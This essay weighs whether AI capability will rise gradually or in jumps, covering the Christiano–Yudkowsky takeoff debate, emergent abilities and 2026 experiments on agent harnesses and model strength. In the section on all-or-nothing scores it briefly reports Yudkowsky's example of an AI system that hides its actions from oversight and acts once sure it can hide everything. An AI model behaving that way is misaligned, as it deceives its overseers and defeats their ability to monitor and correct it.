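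Some of that gradualness comes from the model's assumptions. The model assumes that machines' advantage over people varies smoothly across tasks, so automation spreads a little at a time. It also assumes that firms switch to a machine as soon as it costs the same as a worker. Jones and Tonetti prove that the switch itself then adds nothing to productivity, and the gains come later, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. A machine that was already far better than people when it first became available would break the second assumption and produce an immediate gain. The model shows how slow progress can be when automation is smooth, but not whether automation will be smooth.

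Programming shows a bottleneck more directly. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Using every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of commits (recorded changes to code) by 180%, the number of projects by 50%, and releases of finished software by only 30%. The results fit an elasticity of about 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that has to follow, such as reviewing the code.

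The gains in releases also came in modest steps, about 10% from autocomplete and 20% from agents that work alongside the developer, as the gradual view would predict. But developers choose when to adopt a tool, and matching on past activity can't fully rule out that some adopt one just as a busy period begins. Another caveat is that the scarce input here is human attention rather than tooling. The result also fits the view that expects jumps equally well, since code that piles up without reaching users looks a lot like slack.

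### Complements that take years to change

A harness is fairly easy to replace, but some other complements are not. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a discussion of Jones's work, adds organisational and political change to the possible weak links. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their whole argument on such changes. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, describes a long causal chain between better AI and its effects on society, and argues that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it.

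Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* divides Narayanan and Kapoor's chain from invention to social change into four steps. Researchers invent a method, such as a new way to train models. Companies turn it into products. People and firms adopt the products. Finally, work processes, organisations, laws and norms adapt to them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the whole process to take decades.

For example, a hospital that wants an agent to handle denied insurance claims has to give it access to patient records, decide who answers for its mistakes and find new duties for the staff who did the job before. A better model does little to speed up these changes, and the hospital can't make them all overnight, the way a software company can release a new harness. If complements like these are the scarce ones, output can't jump suddenly even when there is plenty of slack.

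But this slows the use of AI much more than it slows growth in what AI can do. A laboratory can give an agent imitation patient records and an insurer's portal without asking anyone's permission. AI's abilities could therefore jump while its effect on the economy stays gradual, and slow institutions may even help to hide the jump. Yudkowsky argued an extreme version of this in his written debate with Christiano in September 2021. He expected regulation and bureaucracy to keep world output close to its old trend until an AI system acted without anyone's approval, at which point the world would end.

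### The slightly worse version

Christiano's main argument for continuity, from his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, is that for most valuable things, a slightly worse version is easier to make and almost as good. If many people are trying to make the thing, somebody will probably make the worse version first. So before an AI system that transforms the world, there should be one that transforms it a bit less, and people will already have used it. This argument doesn't need a production function.

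Christiano turned this into a forecast about world output, which now doubles about every 25 years. He expects it to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so "gradual" here is still very fast by ordinary standards. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, in which AI advances rapidly without a four-year doubling first.

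The argument applies to slack because a large amount of slack is also a large opportunity. In the fourth year of the example at the start of this section, making the model 10% better would raise output by 0.8%, while making the tooling 10% better would raise it by 9%. Anyone who noticed would stop working on the model and start working on the tools. Astral Codex Ten compares a large overhang of unused ability to a company that designs better and better products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Sales jump when it finally sets one up, but only because the chief executive spent years ignoring an obvious way to make money.

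Christiano uses the same reasoning to explain why humans changed the world so much faster than chimpanzees. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for making technology, so a small change in their brains might have made them much better at it without evolution favouring that change. AI developers do select for usefulness, so they should adopt such improvements as soon as they can.

Yudkowsky accepted that there is usually a worse version, but thought it was often not the one that mattered. In several cases, most of the technology produced far less than most of the result. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was a pile of uranium that almost could, which was of little use to anyone. The Wright brothers built earlier machines, but not ones that flew 80% slower. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

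Yudkowsky's clearest example is the nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron leads on average to k neutrons in the next generation. Over 10,000 generations, the number of neutrons shrinks about 22,000-fold if k is 0.999 and grows about 22,000-fold if k is 1.001. He thinks AI systems that improve AI systems could cross a similar threshold and go from mediocre to great at the job in almost no time.

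How abrupt that would be depends on how long a generation lasts. Neutrons go through 10,000 generations in well under a second. If each round of AI research took a month, the difference between a multiplication factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001 would hardly show up in a year. Christiano's reply to him was roughly along these lines. Christiano argued that AI should overtake human researchers when it improves AI about as fast as they do, and he put the doubling time at that point at around a year rather than weeks. Progress would then speed up. He imagined AI doubling the speed of the whole field, then doubling it again after perhaps six months, and again after another three. If each interval were half the previous one, all the later doublings would happen within a year of the first, so even the continuous progress Christiano described can end in a very steep rise.

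Yudkowsky had cited AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, as a break in the trend. Christiano guessed that much of the rapid progress in Go came from increased spending, as large teams at DeepMind took over a problem that single programmers had worked on. By the time AI could transform the economy, he expected the industry to have spent trillions of dollars on research, leaving few cheap improvements for one company to find. He admitted that he did not know the history of Go programs well, so his argument about AI's future is stronger than his account of AlphaGo.

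Christiano's reasoning seems strongest for tools that developers can see they need and can sell as soon as they have them. It is weaker where developers earn nothing from a tool that is 95% finished. It also assumes that people are free to use what they have. Christiano himself said that a hard takeoff is very likely if people are unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day become willing.

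### Sudden scores

Part of the evidence for sudden abilities came from how researchers graded tests. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small language models did no better than guessing while larger ones did well, with little in between. They called these abilities emergent. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from scoring that gave no partial credit.

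Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and a model gets credit only if every digit is right. If successive models get each digit right 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, and errors on different digits are independent, their scores are 3%, 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%. Someone who tested only the first and last models would report a sudden ability to add, although the underlying skill rose in equal steps. When Schaeffer and colleagues measured how far GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems were from the correct ones, instead of counting perfect answers, most of the suddenness disappeared.

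Later work found that scoring wasn't the whole explanation. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their training loss, which measures how badly they predict text. On some tasks, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value. The pattern remained when they used scores that vary continuously. Improvement past the threshold is still gradual, since a model just beyond it can be only slightly better than chance, but a smoother score won't always give early warning.

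A more basic objection is that many real payoffs are also all-or-nothing. A bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI system that can hide 95% of what it is doing has good reason to do nothing suspicious, while one that is sure of hiding everything can act. A smooth improvement in its skill at hiding can therefore lead to a sudden change in its behaviour. An all-or-nothing score may be the right one for questions about usefulness or danger.

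A program that is 90% right is still useful to a programmer who can fix the rest, but worthless if it has to run unattended. So when a model moves from helping people to working alone, its usefulness can go from rising gradually to being all-or-nothing, even if the model improves at a steady rate. *November Inflection* (Fowler, 2026) quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who described something like this in coding models. He said that models that were getting incrementally better tipped "across an invisible capability line", and much harder problems suddenly came within reach.

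A smooth measure is also useless for forecasting unless somebody thinks to track it. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation works reasonably well for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, and badly for tasks it cannot do at all. He cites a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, which omits programming, mathematics and image generation, all prominent AI abilities by 2025. He expects many more abilities to emerge suddenly. However, the table is nine years older than his essay, so this example shows that people failed to foresee the abilities, not that any of them arrived in a single step.

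### Where the two views part

Both views can accept the same function, but they disagree about whether the lagging input can improve suddenly and how long people will let it lag. After four years in the example, a release that raised tooling from 1.46 to 16 would increase output sixfold at once. But if investors had moved their money into tooling in the first year, there would have been little gap left for such a release to close.

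In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) criticises Jones and Tonetti's model for leaving out this kind of redirection. In the model, new ideas raise productivity across all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. Coey also suggests treating AI agents as an extra workforce that can grow quickly, which might relieve the shortage of human labour that holds back the model's economy.

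If Coey is right, the incentive that Christiano relies on makes jumps less likely, because companies close gaps before they get large. But it also undermines the forecast of slow growth, because the scarce input improves faster than it used to. Progress would then be continuous but fast. For progress to be both continuous and slow, the bottleneck would have to be something that money can't speed up, such as a hospital's procedures or the public's trust.

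Even the scarcest input can sometimes become available in a day, as when a regulator lifts a ban on using AI for certain work. While the ban is in place, investors have little reason to build tools for that work, so no earlier, slightly worse versions go on sale. General models keep improving, though, because other customers pay for them. How much output follows the end of the ban depends on whether anyone prepared for it and how many other bottlenecks remain.

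## The case that better models make tooling matter less

The third view is that a better model can fully make up for poor tools, contrary to the assumption behind the two previous arguments. A capable enough model could plan a job, keep notes and check for errors without a harness, so each new generation of models should need the harness less. In the CES function, this corresponds to an elasticity of substitution above 1.

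### What a harness does for a weaker model

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaClaw*, ask whether harnesses substitute for model ability or complement it. They built an open-source framework for personal agents and describe several ways it lowers the demands on the model. A search through stored notes supplies facts the model would otherwise have to know. Written instructions for a speciality narrow the job. Splitting a large task into parts means no single call to the model has to handle all of it, and ordinary scripts do routine work, such as collecting data, without a model.

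They bet that for most personal office work, a mid-tier model in a good harness can match a top model without one, but they admit that they have not tested this rigorously. The closest evidence they cite is an experiment by the software company LangChain, in which changes to the harness alone raised the completion rate on a set of command-line tasks from 52.8% to 66.5%. LangChain used the same model throughout, so the gain shows only that the harness mattered for that model. Finding out whether the gain shrinks with a stronger model would require testing one.

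### From chess programs to coding agents

A well-known precursor of this view is *The Bitter Lesson*, in which Sutton (2019) argued that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a more general method that uses far more computing power overtakes the program. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Sutton sees the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He thinks two general methods, search and learning, keep improving with more computing power.

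A harness may instruct a model to plan first, then write code, then review it. These instructions reflect the developer's ideas about how to work, and Sutton's argument suggests that they will help weak models and hinder strong ones. The argument does not obviously apply to a shell (a program that runs typed commands), which gives the model access to a computer without prescribing how it should think. It also does not rule out harnesses that try many solutions and keep the best, since that is a form of search.

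Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) tested the argument in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, using machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. They kept the model, hardware and time limit fixed and changed one part of the harness at a time. In the most basic version, the model could only write a complete program as text, and the harness ran it and returned any error message. The next version added a shell and files, so the model could inspect the data, run code and fix mistakes itself. This change had by far the largest effect they measured.

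Almost nothing that Brilliantov and colleagues later added to the agent helped. Four strategies for choosing which earlier solution to build on gave results too close to tell apart. Running three copies of the agent in parallel made no significant difference, and when the copies could also message each other, the share of runs that earned a medal fell from 56% to 33%. The researchers also compared one plain 24-hour session with four published harnesses for this kind of work. With the model GLM 5.2, the plain session earned medals in 62.5% of competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best of the four harnesses. An elaborate harness came out ahead only with a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, and that lead was within the margin of error.

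The 24-hour tests had only three or four runs per task, so they could have missed small benefits. The plain session was also the team's own system, although the team debugged the rival harnesses and tried other settings for some of them. A harness can still be worth using to save money, even if it no longer improves the score. The plain session kept resending its growing history, so its model usage cost about six times as much as one rival's, $12.12 against $1.95 per run.

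To explain the results, Brilliantov and colleagues hypothesize that "post-training ate the harness". Developers now train models inside coding sessions and reward them for planning, running and debugging code, so the models already do things that a harness used to make them do. The evidence comes from DeepSeek V4, where the preview versions gained almost nothing from having a shell, but the final versions, which had much more of this training on comparable base models, clearly gained.

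This evidence counts slightly against the view that models and tools are substitutes. If the hypothesis is right, the same training that made search strategies and retry rules redundant also made the shell more valuable. Better models would then reduce the need for guidance on how to use a computer but make access to one more useful.

### How small a harness can be

The best-known minimal harness is mini-SWE-agent. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues read the source code of eleven coding harnesses for *Harness Engineering* (2026) and found that mini-SWE-agent is a complete harness in about 100 lines. It has a loop, one prompt template, one tool (a shell), a list of past messages, and limits on cost and steps. Its reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source software, are in the same range as those of systems about a thousand times larger.

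The developers reported those results themselves, for different models on different dates, so they are not a controlled comparison, but they do show that a strong model can fix many bugs with very little tooling. Most of the extra code in commercial harnesses has other purposes. Barbaste and colleagues list safety, recovery from failures, cost control and room for extensions. A bank that needs an agent to ask permission before it moves money will still need code for this even with an excellent model.

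### What models absorb and what they leave

Developers of individual harnesses have removed some parts over time and added others. *The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite* (Dai, 2026) traces this in the code of DeepAgents, a LangChain harness that began with many built-in features. Its developers dropped their general instructions to the model, cut the prose explaining how to use tools, and took the planning list out of the default setup, leaving it as an option for one model.

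PI, the lean harness from the image-editing example, grew instead. Its developers still keep the central loop to 796 lines, but the surrounding project has grown to about 146,000. They have added a detailed system for saving an agent's state so that it can resume after a crash, and support for helper agents, which they had earlier rejected. Dai treats these histories as a sign of direction rather than a controlled study. Still, coaching shrank in one project while infrastructure grew in the other, which is roughly what we would expect if models learn the skills that coaching used to supply but still need infrastructure.

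*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) makes a similar distinction between parts of a harness. Parts that compensate for a model's weaknesses, such as detailed step-by-step instructions, tend to become unnecessary as models improve. The need to divide up roles or manage what each agent reads does not obviously depend on the model's strength, and any task longer than the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) will need some harness. The notes add that stronger models make more ambitious harnesses possible, so the total amount of tooling need not fall.

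Absorption also has a mathematical limit. A harness may call a model hundreds of times and combine the answers. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that a model able to perform each step of such a procedure may still be unable to represent the whole procedure. Absorbing it can require a larger model or more reasoning steps. Developers have been providing both, so this limit may delay absorption more than prevent it.

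### A hump-shaped gain

The evidence so far mostly compares middling models with strong ones. If it included very weak models, the gain from a harness might first rise with model strength and then fall. An error report helps a model only if the model would have missed the error on its own and can fix it once told. As models improve, they miss fewer errors but can fix a larger share of them. The following invented example assumes a harness that reports every error.

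| Model | Errors it misses on its own | Errors it can fix once it knows of them | Errors left without the harness | Errors left with the harness | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 95% | 5% | 99.8% | 95% | 5% |
| Middling | 50% | 60% | 70% | 40% | 43% |
| Strong | 1% | 90% | 10.9% | 10% | 8% |

Only the middling model both needs the error reports and has the skill to use them. The reports list all of the weak model's errors, but it can fix almost none of them. The strong model had already caught nearly all of its own errors, much as GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on most commands.

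A hump in percentage points alone would prove little, since even the imaginary harness that tripled every model's odds of success produced one. The hypothesis adds something only if the hump remains when gains are measured in log-odds or, as in the table, by the share of errors removed.

There is decent evidence that tooling at first helps more as models improve. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, tested three models on household tasks in a text-based simulator, such as finding two pencils and putting them in a drawer. On the hardest tasks, a more informative harness raised GPT-5 Mini's score from 17.1% to 61.0%, while two much smaller models stayed at zero in most of the harnesses. The harness helped partly by listing the actions currently possible, which it took directly from the simulator. Even a highly skilled model would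 have to explore to learn this, so this kind of harness may stay useful for longer than one that gives advice.

*Harness-Zero* (2026) covers a wider range of models, though on one benchmark. A second copy of the model acted as the harness, reviewing each proposed step and replacing it if necessary. Compared with a harness made of ordinary code, this changed the score by −12 points for the weakest of four models, then −1, +4 and +1 as the models got stronger. The weakest model replaced 66% of the steps it reviewed, and its changes did more harm than good. The rise from −12 to +4 is hard to dismiss as chance, but the drop from +4 to +1 could easily be chance. Comparisons that leave out very weak models, including the one by Hu and colleagues on reported bugs, are better evidence that the benefit eventually shrinks as models get stronger.

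In *Harness-Zero*, the gain shrinks between the two strongest models, which suggests that models and tools are substitutes, but it grows across the three weakest, which suggests that they are complements. A forecast based on either group alone could be badly wrong outside the range tested.

The level of model ability at which a harness helps most also rises with the difficulty of the task. A model that needs no help with a small bug may be only middling at redesigning a large program, and hopeless at running a company. If researchers keep using the same benchmark as models improve, they will see the harness help less, even though the same models are only starting to benefit from one on harder tasks. Researchers who find that tooling no longer matters therefore need to specify which tasks they mean.

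### Training inside a harness

The main reply to the substitutes view is that training can make a model more dependent on a harness as well as less. Developers increasingly train models inside the harnesses that customers use. This used to require rewriting the harness to fit the training software. *Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids that by placing a relay between the harness and the model. The relay records everything the model reads and writes, and the training software then rewards whatever led to a correct solution. *LEGO-RL* (2026) uses a similar relay.

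To test Polar, Xu and colleagues trained four copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 293 programming tasks, each copy in a different harness. They then measured how many bug reports in SWE-bench Verified each copy could resolve in the harness it was trained in.

| Harness | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | 22.6 |
| PI | 34.2% | 40.4% | 6.2 |
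| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | 4.8 |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | 0.6 |

Qwen Code is the harness made for this family of models, and training the model in it barely raised its score. Codex, made by OpenAI, requires a different way of calling tools and submitting work. The model was nearly useless in Codex before training, and even after training it scored lower there than the untrained model did in the other three harnesses. So a low score in an unfamiliar harness may be a poor measure of a model's programming skill.

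Xu and colleagues did not test the trained copies in other harnesses, so their results do not show that training in one harness makes a model worse in others. *Harness-S* (2026) ran such a test on the same small model, using a different training method. The model still outscored versions trained in other ways when it moved to Claude Code and another unfamiliar harness. But it scored lower in both than in the harness where it had trained, so only some of what it learned carried over.

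Kim and colleagues found a more severe kind of dependence. They trained a model in a harness with minimal tool descriptions, then renamed the tools and merged 13 of them into 5 without changing what they could do. The trained model then succeeded on 2.7% of tasks, compared with 13.5% for the same model without that training. In similar runs, trained models kept calling tools that did not exist. Models trained in a more informative harness handled the change much better.

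Adding a better harness only after training also gave little of the benefit of training with it. In one comparison, a model trained with the informative harness scored 22.5 points higher than one given the same harness only afterwards. These were small models with narrow training, so the effect may be much weaker in the large general models that most people use.

Leading models seem to depend less on a particular harness. Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra never got its best score in Codex, its maker's harness, on any of their three benchmarks, and did best in PI on two of them. Claude Opus 5 did best in its maker's harness on two benchmarks, but on the third it solved five more of the 63 tasks in OpenHands. If training had tied these models tightly to their makers' harnesses, we would expect those harnesses to win more reliably. Kimi K3, though, did best in the more supportive openJiuwen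 every time, by 6 to 11 points, so at least some strong models still need a suitable harness.

### Jumps that arrive with new models

If models and tools are perfect substitutes, an improvement in either one raises capability immediately, without waiting for the other to catch up. Any jump in capability therefore has to come from an equally large improvement in models or tools. As models take over what the harness used to do, that improvement will increasingly be in the model, so jumps should coincide with model releases.

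Models' dependence on particular harnesses would also make jumps in capability coincide with model releases, but for a different reason. If models must train in a new harness to use it well, much of the harness's benefit will not appear until the next model is released. The model and the harness are then strong complements, but an observer who saw only the release would probably credit the model alone.

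The substitutes view also predicts that a weaker model in an elaborate harness can preview what the next model will do in a minimal one. Suppose today's model scores 40% in a minimal harness and 60% in an elaborate one, and its successor scores 62% and 65%. The minimal-harness score jumps by 22 points, but the best available score rises by only 5, and people using the elaborate harness had already seen most of the new ability. If the best score had been rising by 2 points a month, those 5 points would be two and a half months of ordinary progress.

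Such previews have limits. A model on the rising side of the hump cannot use the elaborate harness, so its failure with that harness is weak evidence about how a stronger successor would do. Zhu and colleagues concede that harnesses cannot replace original reasoning when nobody can look up the answer or break the problem into known parts. An elaborate harness can also be slow. The reviewing agent in *Harness-Zero* took 237 seconds per attempt, compared with 100 for mini-SWE-agent. A preview may therefore reveal an ability well before anyone can use it quickly or cheaply.

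Somebody also has to build the harness before the new model arrives. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) studies strong models that write harnesses for weaker ones. If only the new model can write the harness that brings out an ability in the old one, the old model can't preview that ability before the new model exists.

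## Do stronger models gain more from better tooling?

The views set out so far predict different results when a weaker and a stronger model both switch from a plain harness to a better one. The stronger model should gain more if poor tooling holds strong models back, but less if capable models can do the harness's job themselves. Several groups ran versions of this experiment in 2026, and the results depended a good deal on the kind of work.

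### The factorial test

A factorial experiment tests every combination of two factors, such as model and harness. Most benchmarks vary only one. For example, *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker et al., 2026) tested nine models on investment-banking tasks, but its main comparison used a single harness. That comparison ranks the models in that harness but cannot show which would gain most from a different one.

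With more than two models or harnesses, researchers often fit a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of success from the model, the harness and the task. They first fit a version in which a harness adds the same amount to every model's log-odds, then one in which the amount can differ between models. If the second version fits better by more than chance would explain, there is an interaction, and its estimates show which models gain more from each harness.

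The way researchers rank models by strength can also bias the result. If they use scores from the plain harness, a model that scored low there by chance, or because it doesn't suit that harness, will look weak and then seem to gain a lot from switching to a better one. Using a ranking from a separate source avoids this bias.

The biggest practical problem is noise. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so it combines the errors of four scores. If scores are near 50% and each task gets one run, the 95% margin of error is about 27 percentage points with 54 tasks and about 11 with 300. Using the same tasks in every combination narrows the margin, because a task that is hard in one combination tends to be hard in all of them. Even so, an interaction of a few points on a few hundred tasks is weak evidence.

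### Fixing reported bugs

Hu and colleagues ran ten models, five from the Qwen family and five from DeepSeek, in two harnesses on three benchmarks. They ranked the models using an outside index of coding ability. One harness was mini-SWE-agent, the 100-line program described earlier. The other was OpenCode, a full product with its own tools and context handling.

On 300 bug reports from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark, stronger Qwen models gained less from better tooling. With OpenCode, the weakest Qwen model solved 18 more tasks than with the minimal harness (about 6 percentage points) and the strongest solved 8 more (2.67 points), but this decline is well within the margin of error. Among the DeepSeek models, those in the middle gained the most. OpenCode did little for the weakest, and the strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 34.3% with OpenCode and 33.7% with the minimal harness, a difference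 of two tasks.

Hu and colleagues also collected scores from the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Their table gives the gains in percentage points, and the odds here are calculated from the scores. Switching from mini-SWE-agent to OpenHands raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 52.8% to 66.4%, so its odds of success rose from 1.12 to 1.98. The same switch raised Claude 4 Sonnet's score from 64.9% to 70.4%, and its odds from 1.85 to 2.38.

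| Harness replacing mini-SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | +13.6 points, odds × 1.77 | +5.5 points, odds × 1.28 | |
| SWE-agent | +9.6 points, odds × 1.48 | +4.1 points, odds × 1.20 | |
| "Tools" | +10.4 points, odds × 1.54 | +7.5 points, odds × 1.42 | +5.6 points, odds × 1.31 |

The benefit shrinks on both scales in every row, so the decline is not only a ceiling effect. But the three rows are not independent, because they all use the same mini-SWE-agent scores as the baseline. If mini-SWE-agent happened to do badly with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, every row would show a decline. With 500 tasks per entry, the difference between 1.77 and 1.28 is also only about 1.7 standard errors, roughly calculated. Different teams may also have submitted the leaderboard entries at different times and with different settings, so the comparison is not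 controlled.

Even if the decline is real, it may have less to do with general ability than with training on similar tasks. Hu and colleagues point out that this kind of bug-fixing has had a lot of attention from the industry, so developers may have trained newer models on very similar tasks. That training would reduce the help the models need with bug-fixing, but not necessarily with other work.

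### Building programs from scratch

The pattern reversed on the more open-ended benchmarks. In ProgramBench, an agent can run a finished program and has to write its own version from scratch, often tens of thousands of lines long. On a sample of 70 of these tasks, the weaker models did no better with OpenCode than with the minimal harness, and only the newest models consistently did better. The results were similar on GitTaskBench, a set of 54 varied tasks that involve using existing code. There the gains began with Qwen3.6-Max, the second-strongest of the five Qwen models, and DeepSeek-V3.1, the third-strongest of the five DeepSeek models.

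DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows the contrast most clearly. Replacing the minimal harness with OpenCode raised its score by 0.6 points on bug reports and by 7.3 points, from 45.1% to 52.5%, on the full set of 200 ProgramBench tasks. Qwen3.7-Max gained 8.8 points on ProgramBench. An elaborate harness therefore adds little for strong models on the bug-report benchmark, but they still benefit from one on ProgramBench.

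This is the best evidence so far that models and harnesses are complements in Edgeworth's sense, but the samples that included weaker models were small. The newest models have probably also had the most training in using tools, so ability and familiarity with this kind of harness rise together, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

Hu and colleagues tested which parts of a harness mattered by adding components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time, using the two strongest models on ProgramBench.

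| Added component | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised file tools | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| Helper agents designed for this task | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| Automatic shortening of the history | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| All components together | +7.4 | +6.2 |

General-purpose helper agents also lowered both scores. Some parts of an elaborate harness may therefore hurt performance, so "better tooling" is not a single quantity that a developer can increase.

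The successful components seem to have worked mainly by regulating how the agent explored. When copying jq, a data-processing tool, the model tried out the original program 133 times in the minimal harness and passed 25% of the tests. With all the components, it tried the program 43 times and passed 68%. When copying calcurse, a calendar program, the model explored too little in the minimal harness, trying the original only 3 times and passing 62% of the tests. In the fuller harness, it tried the program 45 times and passed 75%. A weaker model might have gathered the same information and still been unable to write the program, which would explain why only strong models gained. This is a guess, because the component tests did not include weaker models.

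### Answering research questions

Starace (2026) tested this question more strictly in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. Before collecting any data, Starace published a prediction that the choice of harness would matter less for more capable models. GAIA is a set of questions that an agent answers by searching the web, reading files and running code. Starace used 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), with five models, three harnesses and three attempts at each question, for a planned total of 6,255 runs.

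The first harness was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result. In the second, the model writes a plan without using any tools and a fresh copy carries it out. The third has a planner, an actor that does the work, and a rater that reviews the answer and can send it back. These are the Level 2 scores after Starace removed attempts affected by a software defect, with the log-odds worked out from them:

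| Model | ReAct | Planner, then executor | Planner, actor and rater | Gain from the rater design over ReAct, in points | The same gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 24% | 51% | 19 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 71% | 74% | 22 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 82% | 84% | 28 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 86% | 75% | 6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 82% | 78% | 2 | 0.1 |

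Contrary to the prediction, the stronger Claude models gained more than the weaker ones on both scales. In the regression, harness effects differed between models by far more than chance would produce. The prediction did hold for these models on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst harness was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus.

Partway through the experiment, Anthropic's service began returning an error code that the company's own software library did not recognise. This spoiled 314 attempts, all using Claude models in one of the two structured harnesses. If those attempts count as failures, the Level 2 gains from the rater design shrink to 11, 10 and 14 points, and the trend almost disappears.

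Counting the spoiled attempts as failures penalizes the harness for a fault in someone else's software. Dropping them may make the harness look better than it is, because the fault arose after the software had trimmed old web addresses from the history, which probably happened more often on long, difficult attempts. If Opus had succeeded on its 43 spoiled attempts in the rater design as often as it did in ReAct, its gain would be about 23 points, compared with 14 if those attempts count as failures and 28 if they are dropped.

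Starace also ran ReAct with different tools from the other two harnesses. ReAct had its standard tools, which included a full web browser but no text editor, while the other two had web search and an editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effects of the harness's structure and its tools.

Comparing the two structured harnesses is cleaner because they had identical tools, and it gives a different answer. The rater design beat the planner-then-executor design by 26 points for Haiku, 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus. It trailed by 4 points for GPT-5.5 and 11 for Gemini. Counting the spoiled attempts as failures changes these figures only a little. Having a rater check the work apparently made up for mistakes that the weakest model made and the stronger ones mostly avoided. This is much closer to what Starace originally predicted, and it fits the view that models and harnesses are substitutes.

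Gemini and GPT-5.5 did best in ReAct and gained little from the rater design, so across all five models the gains rise and then fall as ReAct scores increase. Ranking the models by their ReAct scores partly creates this pattern, for the reason given earlier. Starace thinks the company that made the model matters more than how capable the model is, but with only one model each from Google and OpenAI, the data cannot separate the two explanations. Starace also ran every model with extended reasoning switched off, which may have made outside planning more useful than usual.

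Moving from Sonnet to Opus added only about 4 points in ReAct, the simple harness, but 9 in the rater design. ReAct held Opus back, but it did not cap what a model could achieve, since GPT-5.5 reached 76% in it. These results therefore give no reason to think the elasticity of substitution between models and tools is below 1.

Gundlach and colleagues found similarly inconsistent results on GAIA in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a larger collection of scores covering 18 models and eight benchmarks. The leaderboard mostly compares a general-purpose harness with one built for the benchmark. On GAIA, the specialised harness improved some models and hurt others, and any two models had only a 58% chance of keeping the same order after the switch. On ScienceAgentBench, a harness that lets the model debug its own code made every model cheaper and more accurate. Across the collection, uniform improvements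 and model-specific ones were about equally common.

Gundlach and colleagues found that, after controlling for price and benchmark, the choice of harness explained more of the remaining variation than the choice of model did. Their regression assumes that each harness has the same effect on all models, so it measures how much harnesses matter overall but not which models they help most. They suspect that harnesses raise the returns to expensive models but acknowledge that their data cannot show it.

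### Working at the command line

Li and colleagues tested more recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, in four harnesses on three benchmarks. They found that Claude and GPT can swap places in the rankings when the harness changes. Comparing two harnesses that give different amounts of support helps show whether stronger models gain more. PI is minimal, while openJiuwen limits how long commands can run, resumes work that stops early and prompts the model to check its answer. The table shows how many points each model gained by moving from PI to openJiuwen, with models ordered by average score on Terminal-Bench 4, the hardest of the three benchmarks.

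| Model | Average on Terminal-Bench 4 | Gain on TUA-Bench (general terminal use) | Gain on ALE-CLI (professional work) | Gain on Terminal-Bench 4 (hard command-line tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54% | +1 | −2 | −6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41% | +7 | +1 | +11 |
| GLM-5.3 | 39% | +9 | +1 | +10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17% | +5.6 | +7 | +17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | +5 | +3 | +2 |

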